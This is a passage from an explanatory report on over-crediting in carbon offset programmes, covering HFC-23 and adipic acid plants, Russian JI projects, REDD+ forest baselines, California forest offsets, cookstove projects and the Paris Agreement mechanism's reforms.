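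Plants could also have raised the caps themselves, because the CDM's HFC-23 programme became public in 2003 and the historical period used to set the caps ran to the end of 2004. Munnings and colleagues cite later work by Wara as evidence that plants increased their HFC-23 in those years.

The output cap was much easier to raise than the ratio cap because it used a plant's highest year, so one busy year was enough. The ratio cap used the lowest year, so a plant that ran badly in 2004 gained nothing if it had run well in 2002. For 12 projects in China and Mexico, Munnings and colleagues compared the baselines under the actual caps with those they would expect from 2002 output and normal growth. The actual baselines were 9% to 14% higher, though some of that gap could be ordinary growth that the forecast missed.

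### Whether the credits did more harm than good

Without the CDM, plants would have released most of the gas into the air. Munnings and colleagues found no laws in China or Mexico that required plants to destroy it between 2006 and 2013, and knew of no plant in a developing country that had installed the equipment without credits.

They also argue that the usual criticism counts errors in only one direction. Demand for refrigerant was growing while the caps stayed fixed, so some plants destroyed gas for which they received no credits. The Panel had also noticed this. The table gives their estimates for 2006 to 2013, in tonnes of HFC-23, under three assumptions about how fast emissions would have grown.

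| Growth without the CDM | Credited but not real | Real but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues think the two errors probably roughly cancelled out. That conclusion depends heavily on the growth assumption, and the one in the middle row comes from a single expert's suggestion. The high row takes growth rates for all developing countries, which include new factories, and applies them to old plants that could not have expanded nearly as fast. All three rows start from each plant's emissions in 2002, when the average waste ratio was 3.2%. If plants would have lowered their waste ratios without credits, as the two plants that ran without them did, the estimates of false credits are too low.

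The programme therefore probably issued too many credits, but even in the low row, 72% of the credited reductions were real. That is far better than the record of Indian or Chinese wind farms.

### A lower ratio and a European ban

According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), the Board suspended the methodology in 2010 after its panel investigated. The experts then proposed capping the waste ratio at 1% or 1.4%, and the sixth version of the methodology used 1%. Nearly every plant ran above that, so making extra HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant would no longer earn more credits. But a lower cap does not by itself stop a plant from making refrigerant to earn credits.

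| Cap on the waste ratio | Credits per tonne of refrigerant | Value at $10 a credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | $3,510 |
| 1.4% | 164 | $1,640 |
| 1% | 117 | $1,170 |
| 0.2% | 23 | $230 |

With a 1% cap, the credits could still be worth as much as the refrigerant, before tax. CDM Watch (2011) objected that even this cap was too generous. It had requested 0.2% in 2010, and it calculated that at a credit price of $1, a plant that had already paid for its incinerator would still have reason to run it. However, the lower cap would apply to registered projects only when they renewed their crediting periods.

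Calel (2011), a comment on Schneider's article with the same title, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that a better formula would not be enough. Suppose a plant is worth running only with credits, and would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 5 with one. The Board would rather the plant closed, so it threatens to refuse credits. But if the owner runs the plant anyway, the Board has to choose between issuing 95 credits and letting the plant emit 100 tonnes. It would issue the credits, and because the owner expects this, the threat doesn't close the plant.

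This argument leaves out the buyers. If factories under a cap use the 95 credits, total emissions are 100 tonnes whether or not the Board issues them, so the Board loses nothing by refusing. The Board did refuse to give credits to new HCFC-22 plants, even though they released their gas. But Calel's point helps explain why a regulator that considers only the plant applying for credits might issue them.

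The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in the EU emissions trading system from using credits from HFC-23 or adipic acid projects from 2013, apart from a short grace period for 2012 emissions. The Commission noted that credits encouraged plants to keep making HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer, while EU countries were paying into an international fund to phase it out.

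The ban ended the false credits in that market, but it also ended payment for real destruction of the gas. Munnings and colleagues warn that the CDM plants could release about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they stopped burning it. Without credits, an incinerator only costs its owner money, whereas a wind farm can still earn money by selling electricity.

### Russian plants without their safeguards

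Kyoto's other offset programme, Joint Implementation, covered projects in countries that had emissions limits. For every credit a country issued, it cancelled one tonne of its quota, so in theory a false credit would force it to cut emissions elsewhere. But some countries had quotas far above their emissions and could cancel part of the surplus without cutting anything. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, found that about 95% of the credits came from countries with a large surplus, and that about three-quarters of the credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions.

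Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss also examined three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, the projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then produced more waste gas than ever before. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two of the plants did not increase output of their main product to match.

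In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said the data could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the findings. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why all three projects would make so much more waste at once. The timing is also the best evidence that safeguards work, because the surge came only after the projects dropped them.

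### Adipic acid and production that moved

Making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, produces nitrous oxide. The four CDM projects at adipic acid plants had earned almost a fifth of all CDM credits by 2010. Carbon Market Watch (2010) estimated their profit from credits at about €1,000 per tonne of acid, which in some cases was more than the acid cost to make.

A credited plant could therefore take business from its competitors, many of which had been destroying 90% of their nitrous oxide voluntarily since the 1990s. Suppose an order moves from one of these competitors to a credited plant, and making the acid produces 100 tonnes of emissions before any treatment. The competitor would have destroyed 90 tonnes and released 10. The credited plant destroys all 100 and earns 100 credits, but emissions fall by only 10. The plant accurately measures the gas it destroys, but its baseline is wrong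 because it ignores where the acid would otherwise have come from.

*Industrial N2O Projects Under the CDM* (Schneider, Lazarus and Kollmuss, 2010) found that the credited plants cut nitrous oxide more thoroughly than the industry had before, but also found signs that production had shifted to the countries where those plants operated. Philippe Chauveau of Solvay, an adipic acid maker, replied that new producers added a lot of capacity from 2011 to 2014 without any credits. Solvay had an interest in the outcome, but he had a point. Some production might have moved to these countries anyway, in which case the true baseline would be emissions at a new plant there, which might have released all its nitrous oxide.

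### How the plants gave themselves away

Researchers could detect the HFC-23 problem because there were only about 20 plants, which metered both the refrigerant and the waste gas and published the figures. The plants' eligibility for credits also changed on known dates. The output cap gave researchers short periods to study, because a plant that reached its cap in the middle of a year temporarily had no reason to make extra gas, even though its equipment was the same.

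The clearest evidence comes from only two periods at two plants. Detection was also slow. The Board registered the first HFC-23 project years before CDM Watch filed its request, and by June 2010 HFC-23 projects had received 52% of all CDM credits. Schneider worked on the studies of HFC-23, adipic acid and the Russian plants, so they are not fully independent. However, the Methodologies Panel confirmed the main HFC-23 patterns from the monitoring reports.

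For adipic acid, researchers also had to judge what competitors would have produced, which no meter at the credited plant could measure. It is even harder to tell whether a government has held back a law.

### Governments that gain by not passing a law

The CDM required baselines to reflect national policy, so if China had ordered its factories to destroy HFC-23, the baseline would have fallen to almost nothing and the credits would have disappeared. The 11 Chinese plants that Munnings and colleagues studied expected about 66 million credits a year. At $10 each, these were worth almost $660 million, and the government would take about $430 million of that in tax. Destroying the gas cost less than €66 million. A law requiring destruction would have protected the climate just as well, but China would have lost the large income from credits.

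A government could also gain by adopting a policy that raised emissions. If it supported coal power, for example, a new wind farm would displace more emissions and so earn more credits.

The CDM Executive Board responded by dividing policies into two types in its *Clarifications on the consideration of national and/or sectoral policies and circumstances*. An E+ policy favours technologies or fuels with higher emissions. It counts in the baseline only if the country had it in place before 11 December 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. An E− policy favours technologies with lower emissions, such as a subsidy for renewable energy. Developers may leave it out of the baseline if the country introduced it after 11 November 2001, when governments adopted the CDM's rules.

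In an earlier version of the rule, the CDM Executive Board told developers to leave recent E− policies out of the baseline. Under the final wording, developers "need not" take these policies into account, so they can choose, and they will usually prefer the higher baseline they get by leaving them out.

The E− rule gives governments less reason to delay climate policy, but it does so by allowing false credits. Suppose a country starts a subsidy in 2005 that makes 30 wind farms profitable. Developers can leave the subsidy out when they calculate returns, show that the farms would lose money, and earn credits for all 30. The farms would have been built with the subsidy alone, so none of the credits represents an extra reduction.

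The rule was also hard to apply. *The application of E+/E- policies in the assessment of additionality*, a working paper by the CDM Executive Board's secretariat, points out that the subsidy in a guaranteed wind tariff depends on the future cost of fossil fuels. It asks whether separate tariffs for renewable power should count as E+ or E− policies at all, a question that also mattered in the dispute over Chinese wind farms. Binding laws were difficult to fit into the rule too. The paper treats a compulsory efficiency standard for buildings as an E− policy, although the additionality tool normally rejected projects that the law already required.

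The paper names no country that had held back a law to protect its credits, so the size of the problem is unknown. But under newer programmes, governments may still have to choose between passing such a law and keeping the credits. The Climate Action Reserve (2023), a voluntary registry, issues credits to adipic acid plants in China only if no law or emissions trading scheme requires them to cut their nitrous oxide. This avoids paying for cuts that are already required by law, but China would lose the credits if it passed such a law.

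## How forest and cookstove projects chose their baselines

A developer can also get a generous baseline without misreporting anything or emitting any extra gas, because approved methodologies leave many decisions open. Two developers can apply the same methodology to the same forest, make different choices, and get baselines that differ by a factor of ten or more. A validator who only checks each choice against the rules would have to approve both.

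The best-studied examples are projects that pay to keep tropical forests standing, known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). They supply nearly a quarter of the credits in the voluntary market. The CDM never accepted them, largely because it was hard to guarantee that the credits would be real. Most of the projects researchers have studied are registered with Verra.

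### A forest with no history of clearing

An intact forest has no record of past emissions from which to estimate a baseline, as a factory does, because Verra requires the project area to be fully forested on the day the project starts. The developer therefore measures how fast people cleared a larger area, called the reference region, over roughly the previous ten years. From that rate, the developer predicts how many hectares of the project's forest would disappear without the project, then multiplies that number by the carbon each hectare would release.

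*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) describes the four methodologies that most of these projects used. All four let the developer choose the reference region. Three required it to resemble the project in features such as slope, soil, roads and land ownership, usually to within 10% to 30%, while the fourth set no numerical limit.

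The developer then used the region's history to forecast future clearing. Depending on the methodology, the forecast could be the average past rate or a trend line fitted to past clearing. If clearing had been speeding up, a trend line could predict far more of it than an average would. One methodology used an S-shaped curve, which can rise very steeply in a project's first years.

Finally, the developer had to decide how much of the region's predicted clearing would fall inside the project. Two methodologies applied the regional rate to the project's area. The two most popular ones used a computer-generated risk map and assumed that people would clear the riskiest land first. Only the clearing that the map placed inside the project's boundary counted towards the baseline, so the developer stood to earn more from a map that placed more clearing there.

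Suppose a project protects 50,000 hectares of forest, and clearing one hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over five years the project loses 500 hectares, and there is no leakage.

| The developer's choices | Predicted clearing without the project (hectares) | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Remote reference region, average rate of 0.4% a year | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Region with a main road, average rate of 0.8% a year | 2,000 | 600,000 |
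| Region with a main road, rising trend averaging 1.2% a year | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, with a risk map that puts a third more clearing inside the project | 4,000 | 1,400,000 |

The baseline rises fourfold from the first row to the last, but the credits rise sevenfold because the developer subtracts the same 500 hectares each time. If the first row is the true baseline, six out of seven credits in the last row are false.

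### Seven baselines for each forest

The differences in real projects can be even larger. West, Bomfim and Haya took four registered projects, each using a different methodology, and calculated seven alternative baselines for each. The figures below are the hectares of clearing predicted in a project's first five years.

| Project | Developer's baseline | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
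|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 6,428 | 840 | 2,373 |
| Brazil | 3,199 | 311 | 8,713 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 30,544 | 10,020 | 28,887 |
| Peru | 17,056 | 2,843 | 21,466 |

For the Brazilian project, the choice of mapping algorithm mattered most. Under the methodology the project had used, one algorithm put 8,713 hectares of clearing inside the boundary and another put 320. Both come with the same software package, which many developers use.

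To limit this freedom, the rules required developers to make several maps and keep the most accurate. Developers scored each map by how well it would have predicted past clearing, from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. The two methodologies originally required a score of at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape. Later versions based the threshold on how much of the region people had recently cleared, so the threshold could be very low. In an earlier review of nine projects, all of which validators had accepted, West found that the best score was 11.7% and that three were below 1%.

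Over the full period studied, 23 of the 28 alternative baselines were lower than the one the developer had chosen. One would expect this if developers picked the options that earned the most credits, but it does not prove that they did. A developer could also overestimate honestly, by assuming that an alarming trend would continue. The researchers, whose work Carbon Market Watch funded, had to reconstruct the reference regions and interpret some unclear instructions. For the Congolese project, they used land around the project instead of the official reference region, which was about 650 kilometres away and apparently more populated and closer to large markets.

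### What happened in similar forests

To find out which of the possible baselines was closest to the truth, researchers used satellite records to compare forests in projects with similar forests that had no project. Changes in crop prices or government policy affect both, so this comparison can allow for events that a developer could not have foreseen.

Thales West and colleagues first did this in 2020 for 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. Many developers had based their forecasts on the high rates of clearing before 2004, but the government then cracked down and clearing fell sharply until 2012. The projects' baselines credited them with some of this fall. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one of the 12 baselines followed a trend consistent with the comparison forests.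 That baseline belonged to the Suruí project, whose designers had built local indigenous knowledge into their model. The project later collapsed because illegal miners and ranchers moved in.

Brazil's crackdown might have made its projects look unusually bad. So West, Wunder and colleagues studied projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, where national deforestation had not fallen in the same way (*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, 2023). For each project, they drew circles of the same size elsewhere in the country and looked for a weighted mix of circles that had lost forest at the same pace before the project began. They used this mix, called a synthetic control, to estimate what would have happened without the project.

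Acceptable comparisons were available for 26 project sites. Six of these showed a significant reduction in forest clearing, four in Peru and none in Africa. For the 18 projects with published baselines, developers had predicted up to 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls supported about 5.5 million, or 6%. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions, nearly three times the estimated real reduction.

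Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in 2022. They matched squares of forest about 30 metres across inside 40 projects with similar squares outside. According to Verra, they found less clearing in 34 projects and slightly more in the other six. Overall, the projects had reduced deforestation by 47% in their first five years.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that the projects lost about 0.2% of their forest a year and the matched land lost about 0.4%, so the projects reduced annual loss by about 0.2 percentage points. West and colleagues found effects of about that size in Peru and Africa, although the African result was not statistically significant. A project that halves a small risk of deforestation is useful, but it still receives too many credits if the developer's baseline assumed a large risk.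 In Peru, the average project saved 686 hectares a year by one estimate and 1,269 by another, while the average baseline assumed that people would have cleared 3,661.

### The objections to the comparison forests

In January 2023 the Guardian used these studies to report that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. Verra responded in a review, calling both of West's studies "patently unreliable" and the one by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues mostly reliable. It argued that West's comparisons ignored forest type, farming practices and other local causes of clearing, and used too few comparison areas. It also argued that developers choose forests under serious threat, while West had probably compared them with forests nobody was trying to clear.

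The most detailed critique is *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023). Some of its authors worked at Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and others had roles with Verra or with Conservation International, a charity that has its own carbon credit project in Peru. These authors have an interest in the outcome, but many of their points can be checked.

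#### Poor matches

The Congolese project is the clearest example. Its land is dense rainforest, but three of the four areas in its synthetic control are mostly savanna, and the fourth is more than 600 kilometres away. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of the four areas contained one. This is a serious flaw because the comparison leaves out the main threat the project was meant to remove.

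West and colleagues tested their matches by checking that the synthetic control stayed close to the project in the years just before it began, allowing a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area. Mitchard and colleagues point out that ten of the projects had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in total by then, so the allowed gap could be larger than all the forest loss the synthetic control was meant to reproduce. When Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed at least one.

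They also removed one step, a filter that favoured comparison areas with similar clearing around them. This reversed the result for seven sites. One Colombian project went from having 7,000 hectares less clearing than its comparison to having 2,500 hectares more. Results this unstable are weak evidence about any single project, but they do not show that the original baselines were right.

#### Satellite data and arithmetic

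West's 2023 study used a global map of forest loss that misses some clearing and wrongly marks some standing forest as cleared. If the map makes the same errors everywhere, a project's effect shrinks in a predictable way:

**measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)**

The map's makers estimated that it detected 83% of clearing in wet tropical forests, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. If a project there saved 1,000 hectares compared with similar land, the map would show 828. Another study estimated a detection rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 8% in drier parts of Africa. The map would show only 110 of the 1,000 hectares there, so a highly successful project could look like a failure.

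Mitchard and colleagues also found two errors in how West and colleagues calculated real credits. They had compared their results with the 89 million credits that developers predicted, although Verra had issued only about 65 million. They had also included clearing from before the projects began when they calculated the carbon saved per hectare of avoided clearing. In Ecosystem Marketplace's *Science vs West*, Everland, which represents project developers, made a similar complaint about overstated baselines.

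Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. The projects with significant reductions were all in Peru, Colombia and Cambodia, so the error rates for wet forest probably apply to them. Using those rates raises the share to about 12%. The African projects are harder to judge because the map could have missed real successes there. The share could therefore be well above 12%, but most of the credits remain unsupported after the corrections that have good evidence behind them.

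#### Were the forests under threat?

Much of the dispute is about whether people would otherwise have cleared the projects' forests. Mitchard and colleagues note that the projects lost only 0.21% of their forest a year, compared with 0.47% across the six countries, and suggest that many of the projects were in places with an above-average risk of clearing. If so, the low rate suggests that the projects worked. But the rate would also be low in remote forests that nobody wants to farm, with or without a project.

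In their 2025 article, West and colleagues reply more generally to the industry's criticisms, arguing that developers rarely used the local knowledge that Verra says their baselines contain, and almost always worked from satellite images with no input from local people. They also accept that results depend on the method and that no single method of comparison after the fact is definitive. Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, took a middle position in *The REDD controversy*. It noted that West and colleagues had rejected poor matches by a fixed rule and satisfied the reviewers at *Science*, and it considered many of the disputed points too subtle to change the overall picture.

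### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Tang, Yang and colleagues later ran a larger study, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (2025), which used synthetic controls to test 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% of the projects met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. Eos' *REDD Results and Realities* reports that preserved forest accounted for 13.2% of the credits. Many of the projects that missed their targets still saved some forest.

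*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, published by Swinfield, Williams and colleagues in April 2026, combined six evaluations, including those by West, Guizar-Coutiño and Tang, covering 44 projects. It found that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, so about 9% of what they claimed was real. The 95% confidence interval for the 10.7 figure is wide, from 5.4 to 26.5.

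A few large projects account for much of the excess. Without the nine that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed. West and Guizar-Coutiño both co-wrote the synthesis, so it is not an outside check on their work. It does show that developers claimed too much by either researcher's method, although the two methods gave very different impressions in 2023.

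#### Testing the data objection

Swinfield and colleagues also tested whether global maps miss clearing that the developers' own maps detect. Inside 36 projects, a European Union map of tropical moist forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers' maps showed 0.17%. This is good evidence against the objection for evaluations that used the European map. But Mitchard and colleagues criticised a different map, so the test does not settle whether West's 2023 results were too low. Developers rarely published rates of clearing for their reference regions, so nobody could repeat the test there.

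#### Reference regions that were easier to reach

Seventeen projects had published maps of their reference regions, so the researchers could compare the regions with the projects. The regions were generally easier to reach and already had less forest, both of which usually mean more clearing. The developer of one project in Peru used land just outside the project boundary as its reference region. The average travel time there was about 14 hours, compared with more than 25 inside the project, and 78% of the land was forested, compared with 95%.

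This bears directly on Verra's argument about threatened forests. Project areas were often harder to reach than their reference regions, which developers said showed what would happen in the project areas without the projects. Unmeasured differences between the two could still matter. The researchers measured remoteness by travel time to health care in 2019, which may be a poor guide to the cost of getting timber or cattle to market.

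#### Splitting the excess between its causes

Swinfield and colleagues started from the independent estimate of avoided clearing for the same 17 projects, then substituted the developers' choices one at a time.

| Estimate | Avoided clearing (% of forest a year) |
|---|---|
| Independent comparison | 0.18 |
| With the developer's figure for clearing inside the project | 0.20 |
| With the developer's reference region as well | 0.64 |
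| Adjusted for the developers' maps showing less clearing | 0.35 |
| Amount the developer claimed | 0.95 |

The choice of reference region added 0.44 points. Adjusting for the developers' maps subtracted 0.29 points, so the maps seem to have reduced the over-crediting. The remaining 0.60 points, the largest part, presumably came from the models that used past clearing to forecast future clearing.

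This split is rough because the researchers had to infer the map adjustment from rates inside the projects, and they attributed the unexplained remainder to the models. Clearing in the reference regions was 1.7 times as fast as in the independent comparison areas, but with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant.

They also found most developers could have made a more credible estimate with another approved methodology or different settings. For four projects, the most cautious of the four methodologies gave results not significantly different from the independent evaluations. The rules therefore allowed reasonable baselines, but developers and certifiers both earned more from higher ones. In late 2023, Verra replaced these methodologies with one that gives developers much less choice.

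Developers also had some choice over how much to deduct for leakage. A review cited by West and colleagues found that 75 projects had deducted 2.6% on average for people moving elsewhere and 4.4% for effects on timber and crop markets. A separate study of the forest sector put average leakage at about 40%, though its estimates ranged from slightly below zero to 100%. The baseline comparisons above mostly ignore leakage, so the share of credits that are real may be lower still.

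### American forests above the regional average

California's carbon market lets companies meet part of their obligations with credits from forests anywhere in the country except Hawaii. Most of these credits come from owners who promise to store more carbon in forests they could otherwise log more heavily. California tried to avoid the disputes over private forecasts by using a standard baseline, the average carbon stored in forests of the same broad type in the same region. An owner whose forest holds more than the average can earn credits for most of the difference at the start, on the assumption that ordinary management would have reduced the forest's carbon to that average.

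Suppose a region is half fir forest, which normally stores 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide an acre, and half pine, which stores 100, so the regional average is 150. The owner of 10,000 acres of ordinary fir can enrol and receive 500,000 credits for storing 50 tonnes an acre above the average. The owner of ordinary pine is already below the average and has little reason to join. The average is correct for the region, but this self-selection produces credits for carbon that fir normally stores anyway.

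Grayson Badgley and colleagues tested for this in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (2022) by comparing each project with forests that had a similar mix of tree species, instead of the broad regional average. They estimated that 30 million credits, or 29% of those they analysed (90% confidence interval 20% to 38%), were false. These credits were worth about $410 million at the time.

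The California Air Resources Board, which runs the programme, disputed the findings. A standard baseline is defensible because the regulator does not have to rely on owners' accounts of how much timber they would have cut. But owners still choose which land to enrol, and a coarse average leaves plenty of land where the owner profits from the error. Averaging over smaller groups of forests would help, until the groups contained too few forests to give a reliable figure.

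The 29% covers only this one fault. Some of the other 71% of credits may not have been real either, because even where the average was measured correctly, the owner may never have planned to log down to it. Probst and colleagues estimated that none of the credits from American forest management projects were real.

### Cookstoves and a chain of small errors

About a third of the world's people cook over wood, charcoal or other smoky fuels. Cookstove projects give or sell them more efficient stoves and earn credits for the fuel they save. A single stove saves only a few tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so developers survey a sample of homes and fill the gaps with default values. A simplified version of the calculation is:

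**credits per stove = wood saved × share of stoves in use × non-renewable share × emissions per tonne of wood**

The non-renewable share is the part of the wood that does not grow back. If a forest regrows as fast as people gather wood from it, the new trees absorb the carbon that the fires release, and burning less wood does little to reduce carbon dioxide in the long run. Nobody can measure this share at the stove, because it depends on how much wood grows and how much people collect across a whole region.

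Each of these figures can be somewhat too high without looking absurd. In the following invented example, burning a tonne of wood releases 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| | Developer's figure | True figure | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood saved per stove in use (tonnes a year) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Share of stoves in use | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Non-renewable share | 90% | 40% | 2.3 |
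| Credits per stove | 2.9 | 0.5 | 5.6 |

No figure is overstated by much more than a factor of two, but the errors multiply, so the developer receives five to six times as many credits as it should. A validator who checks each figure separately could easily miss this.

Annelise Gill-Wiehl, Daniel Kammen and Barbara Haya wrote the main study of these errors, *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024). They compared the assumptions in five methodologies with published research, and estimated that the projects in their sample had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. The non-renewable share of wood was the most important source of error. Developers also overestimated how many families adopted the new stoves and kept using them, and how much fuel the stoves saved. They gave too little weight to families who kept using the old stove alongside the new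 one.

Projects that metered fuel use over-credited much less. The methodology that required metering over-credited by a factor of only about 1.5, because a meter replaces several assumptions with measurements. A meter cannot show how much of the wood would have grown back, or what the family would have burned without the new stove. However, metering is easiest for stoves that run on gas or electricity, where those questions matter less to the monitoring.

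Gold Standard's objection that the study had not found actual overestimation has some force for individual projects. The researchers mostly replaced developers' figures with better general estimates and did not visit each project to count the stoves in use, so a well-run project could deserve more credits than they allowed. The objection is much less convincing for the average project, whose credits would be justified only if most families used their stoves far more than families in other studies did.

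### Baselines set above what poor households emit

Some cookstove baselines are deliberately set above families' current emissions. A very poor family may burn little fuel because it cannot afford or gather enough to cook properly, heat its home or boil its drinking water. Development experts call this suppressed demand. The CDM's rules let some methodologies set the baseline at the emissions the family would produce if it could meet its basic needs.

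Suppose a family burns 2 tonnes of wood a year but would need 4 to cook enough food and boil all its water. A new stove needs half as much wood, so the family can now meet all its needs with 2 tonnes. Its life improves a good deal, but its emissions stay the same. The project earns no credits if its baseline is 2 tonnes of wood, but if the baseline is 4, it earns credits for saving 2 tonnes that the family never burned.

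One argument for the higher baseline is fairness. With an ordinary baseline, a developer earns most by working with households that already burn a lot of fuel, and has little reason to help the poorest because they burn too little to generate many credits. Waiting to help them may also cost more in the end, because a family that becomes better off may buy a dirty stove or generator and keep it for years.

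Whether the credits are real depends on what would have happened to the family's income. If the family would soon have been able to afford 4 tonnes of wood, the stove prevents emissions that would otherwise have occurred, and the higher baseline is roughly right. If the family would have stayed poor for another 20 years, the baseline is too high throughout. At 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood, and assuming none of the wood would have grown back, the project earns 3.6 credits a year. If a factory under a cap uses them, total emissions rise by 3.6 tonnes. Paying for the stove with a grant would avoid this, but the project would have to compete for aid money with everything else that poor families need.

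## Proposed repairs and what each one fixes

Regulators have tried to repair most of these faults, most completely in the rulebook of the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, which countries set up under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement to replace the CDM. Its Supervisory Body adopted standards for additionality and baselines in 2025, and its expert panel has since drafted revisions of both. The voluntary registries are following. Under its *Requirements for Baseline Determination in Methodologies*, Gold Standard will retire methodologies that don't match the Paris rules and require updated ones for credits dated 2026. Global Carbon Council's *GCC 2.0 Draft Standard for setting baselines below Business As Usual BAU* (2026) also borrows the Paris approach.

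### Tighter versions of the old tests

UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies* keeps investment analysis as the default test but closes several gaps that CDM developers used. Developers' figures must now be consistent with what they showed their managers and lenders, a rule aimed at those who gave the bank one forecast and the Board another. If other companies could build the same project, the developer must use the more conservative of its own benchmark and the usual one for that industry and country. Barrier analysis is mainly for households and small organisations that can't easily borrow.

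These rules make it harder to misreport a project's finances. They help little with solar farms, where an honest error in the forecast can still exceed the value of the credits.

The Paris rules also reverse the CDM's treatment of climate policy. Under the UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, the estimate of what would happen without the project must include policies already in force or due to start, and must assume that companies obey the law. The developer of a wind farm that a subsidy already makes profitable can no longer leave the subsidy out of the estimate, and a landfill operator can't earn credits by arguing that other operators ignore the methane rules.

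This brings back the worry that a government will hold back a law to protect its credits. The standard makes an exception for laws that name the crediting mechanism as a way to carry them out. Under such a rule, China could have ordered its factories to destroy HFC-23 and kept the credits by naming the mechanism in the order. Those credits would be genuine only if the government would not have acted without them, which no auditor can establish.

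### Positive lists and standard benchmarks

With a positive list, the regulator decides that a whole type of project is additional, so developers don't have to prove it and have no reason to skew their figures. Down To Earth reports that the Supervisory Body told its experts to drop formal lists of approved and banned technologies because the additionality test already covers eligibility. But the standard still allows something similar. A methodology's proponent can show that all projects of one kind in one region pass a test, and the finding then holds for a limited time, such as three years.

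Lists work best where types of project differ sharply in how much they depend on credits. Coal mine methane projects depend on them so heavily that a regulator can approve most of these projects without studying each mine. Credits usually make a large difference to landfill gas projects too. The first methodology that the Supervisory Body adopted was for landfill gas, according to Mayer Brown's *COP30 Approves Key Decisions On Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms* (2025).

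The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a non-profit that sets a quality standard for voluntary credits, also judges whole methodologies. In July 2024 it denied its label to eight renewable energy methodologies because they did not test additionality rigorously enough. Argus Media's *Renewable energy carbon credits not eligible for CCP* (2024) reports that the decision excluded 236 million unretired credits, about a third of the voluntary market's supply.

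The Council has since given its label to Verra's revised methodology for wind, solar and other grid-connected renewables, along with a methodology for coal mine methane, Verra (2026) announced in May. The renewables approval depends on developers using Verra's updated additionality tool, according to ESG News' *ICVCM Approves GCC Standard And Sets Tougher Conditions For Carbon Credit Integrity*. Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity* adds that credits already issued under the methodology remain unlabelled. In August the Council also approved rules for landfill gas and rice paddies, Verra (2026) reported. The Council bases the label on a methodology's rules, so buyers can't use it to predict how the projects will turn out.

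Self-selection can still undermine a list. The Paris standard offers a shortcut for projects that beat a performance threshold, if they are at least 90% likely to be additional. Suppose companies are considering 1,000 efficient boilers, of which they would install 100 anyway and 900 only with extra money. A survey would show that 90% of the boilers need help. But if credits are large enough to make only 200 of the 900 worthwhile, and the owners of the 100 apply too, then a third of the 300 projects are non-additional. The 90% has to hold among the projects that apply, which is much harder to estimate than the share in the whole market.

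Standard benchmarks apply a common rule to baselines, as lists do to additionality. The developer compares the project with similar plants instead of with its own past. The Paris standard sets the benchmark at the average of the best 20% of plants, or a smaller group. The CDM had a similar option, but developers could pick a historical baseline when that gave them more credits. Under the Paris standard, the methodology determines which type of baseline applies, and historical baselines are offered mainly where data on comparable plants are scarce.

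A benchmark largely removes the reward for running one's own plant badly, since one plant barely moves the average. It also reduces the number of credits. Suppose the benchmark is the average for the best plants in an industry, 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product. An old plant that improves from 2.4 to 1.7 makes a large cut but earns nothing. A company that was already going to build a plant emitting 1.4 earns 0.2 credits per tonne of product without changing its plans, unless the additionality test excludes it. California's forest programme had the same problem when owners of naturally carbon-rich forest enrolled against a regional average.

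### Baselines set by the regulator

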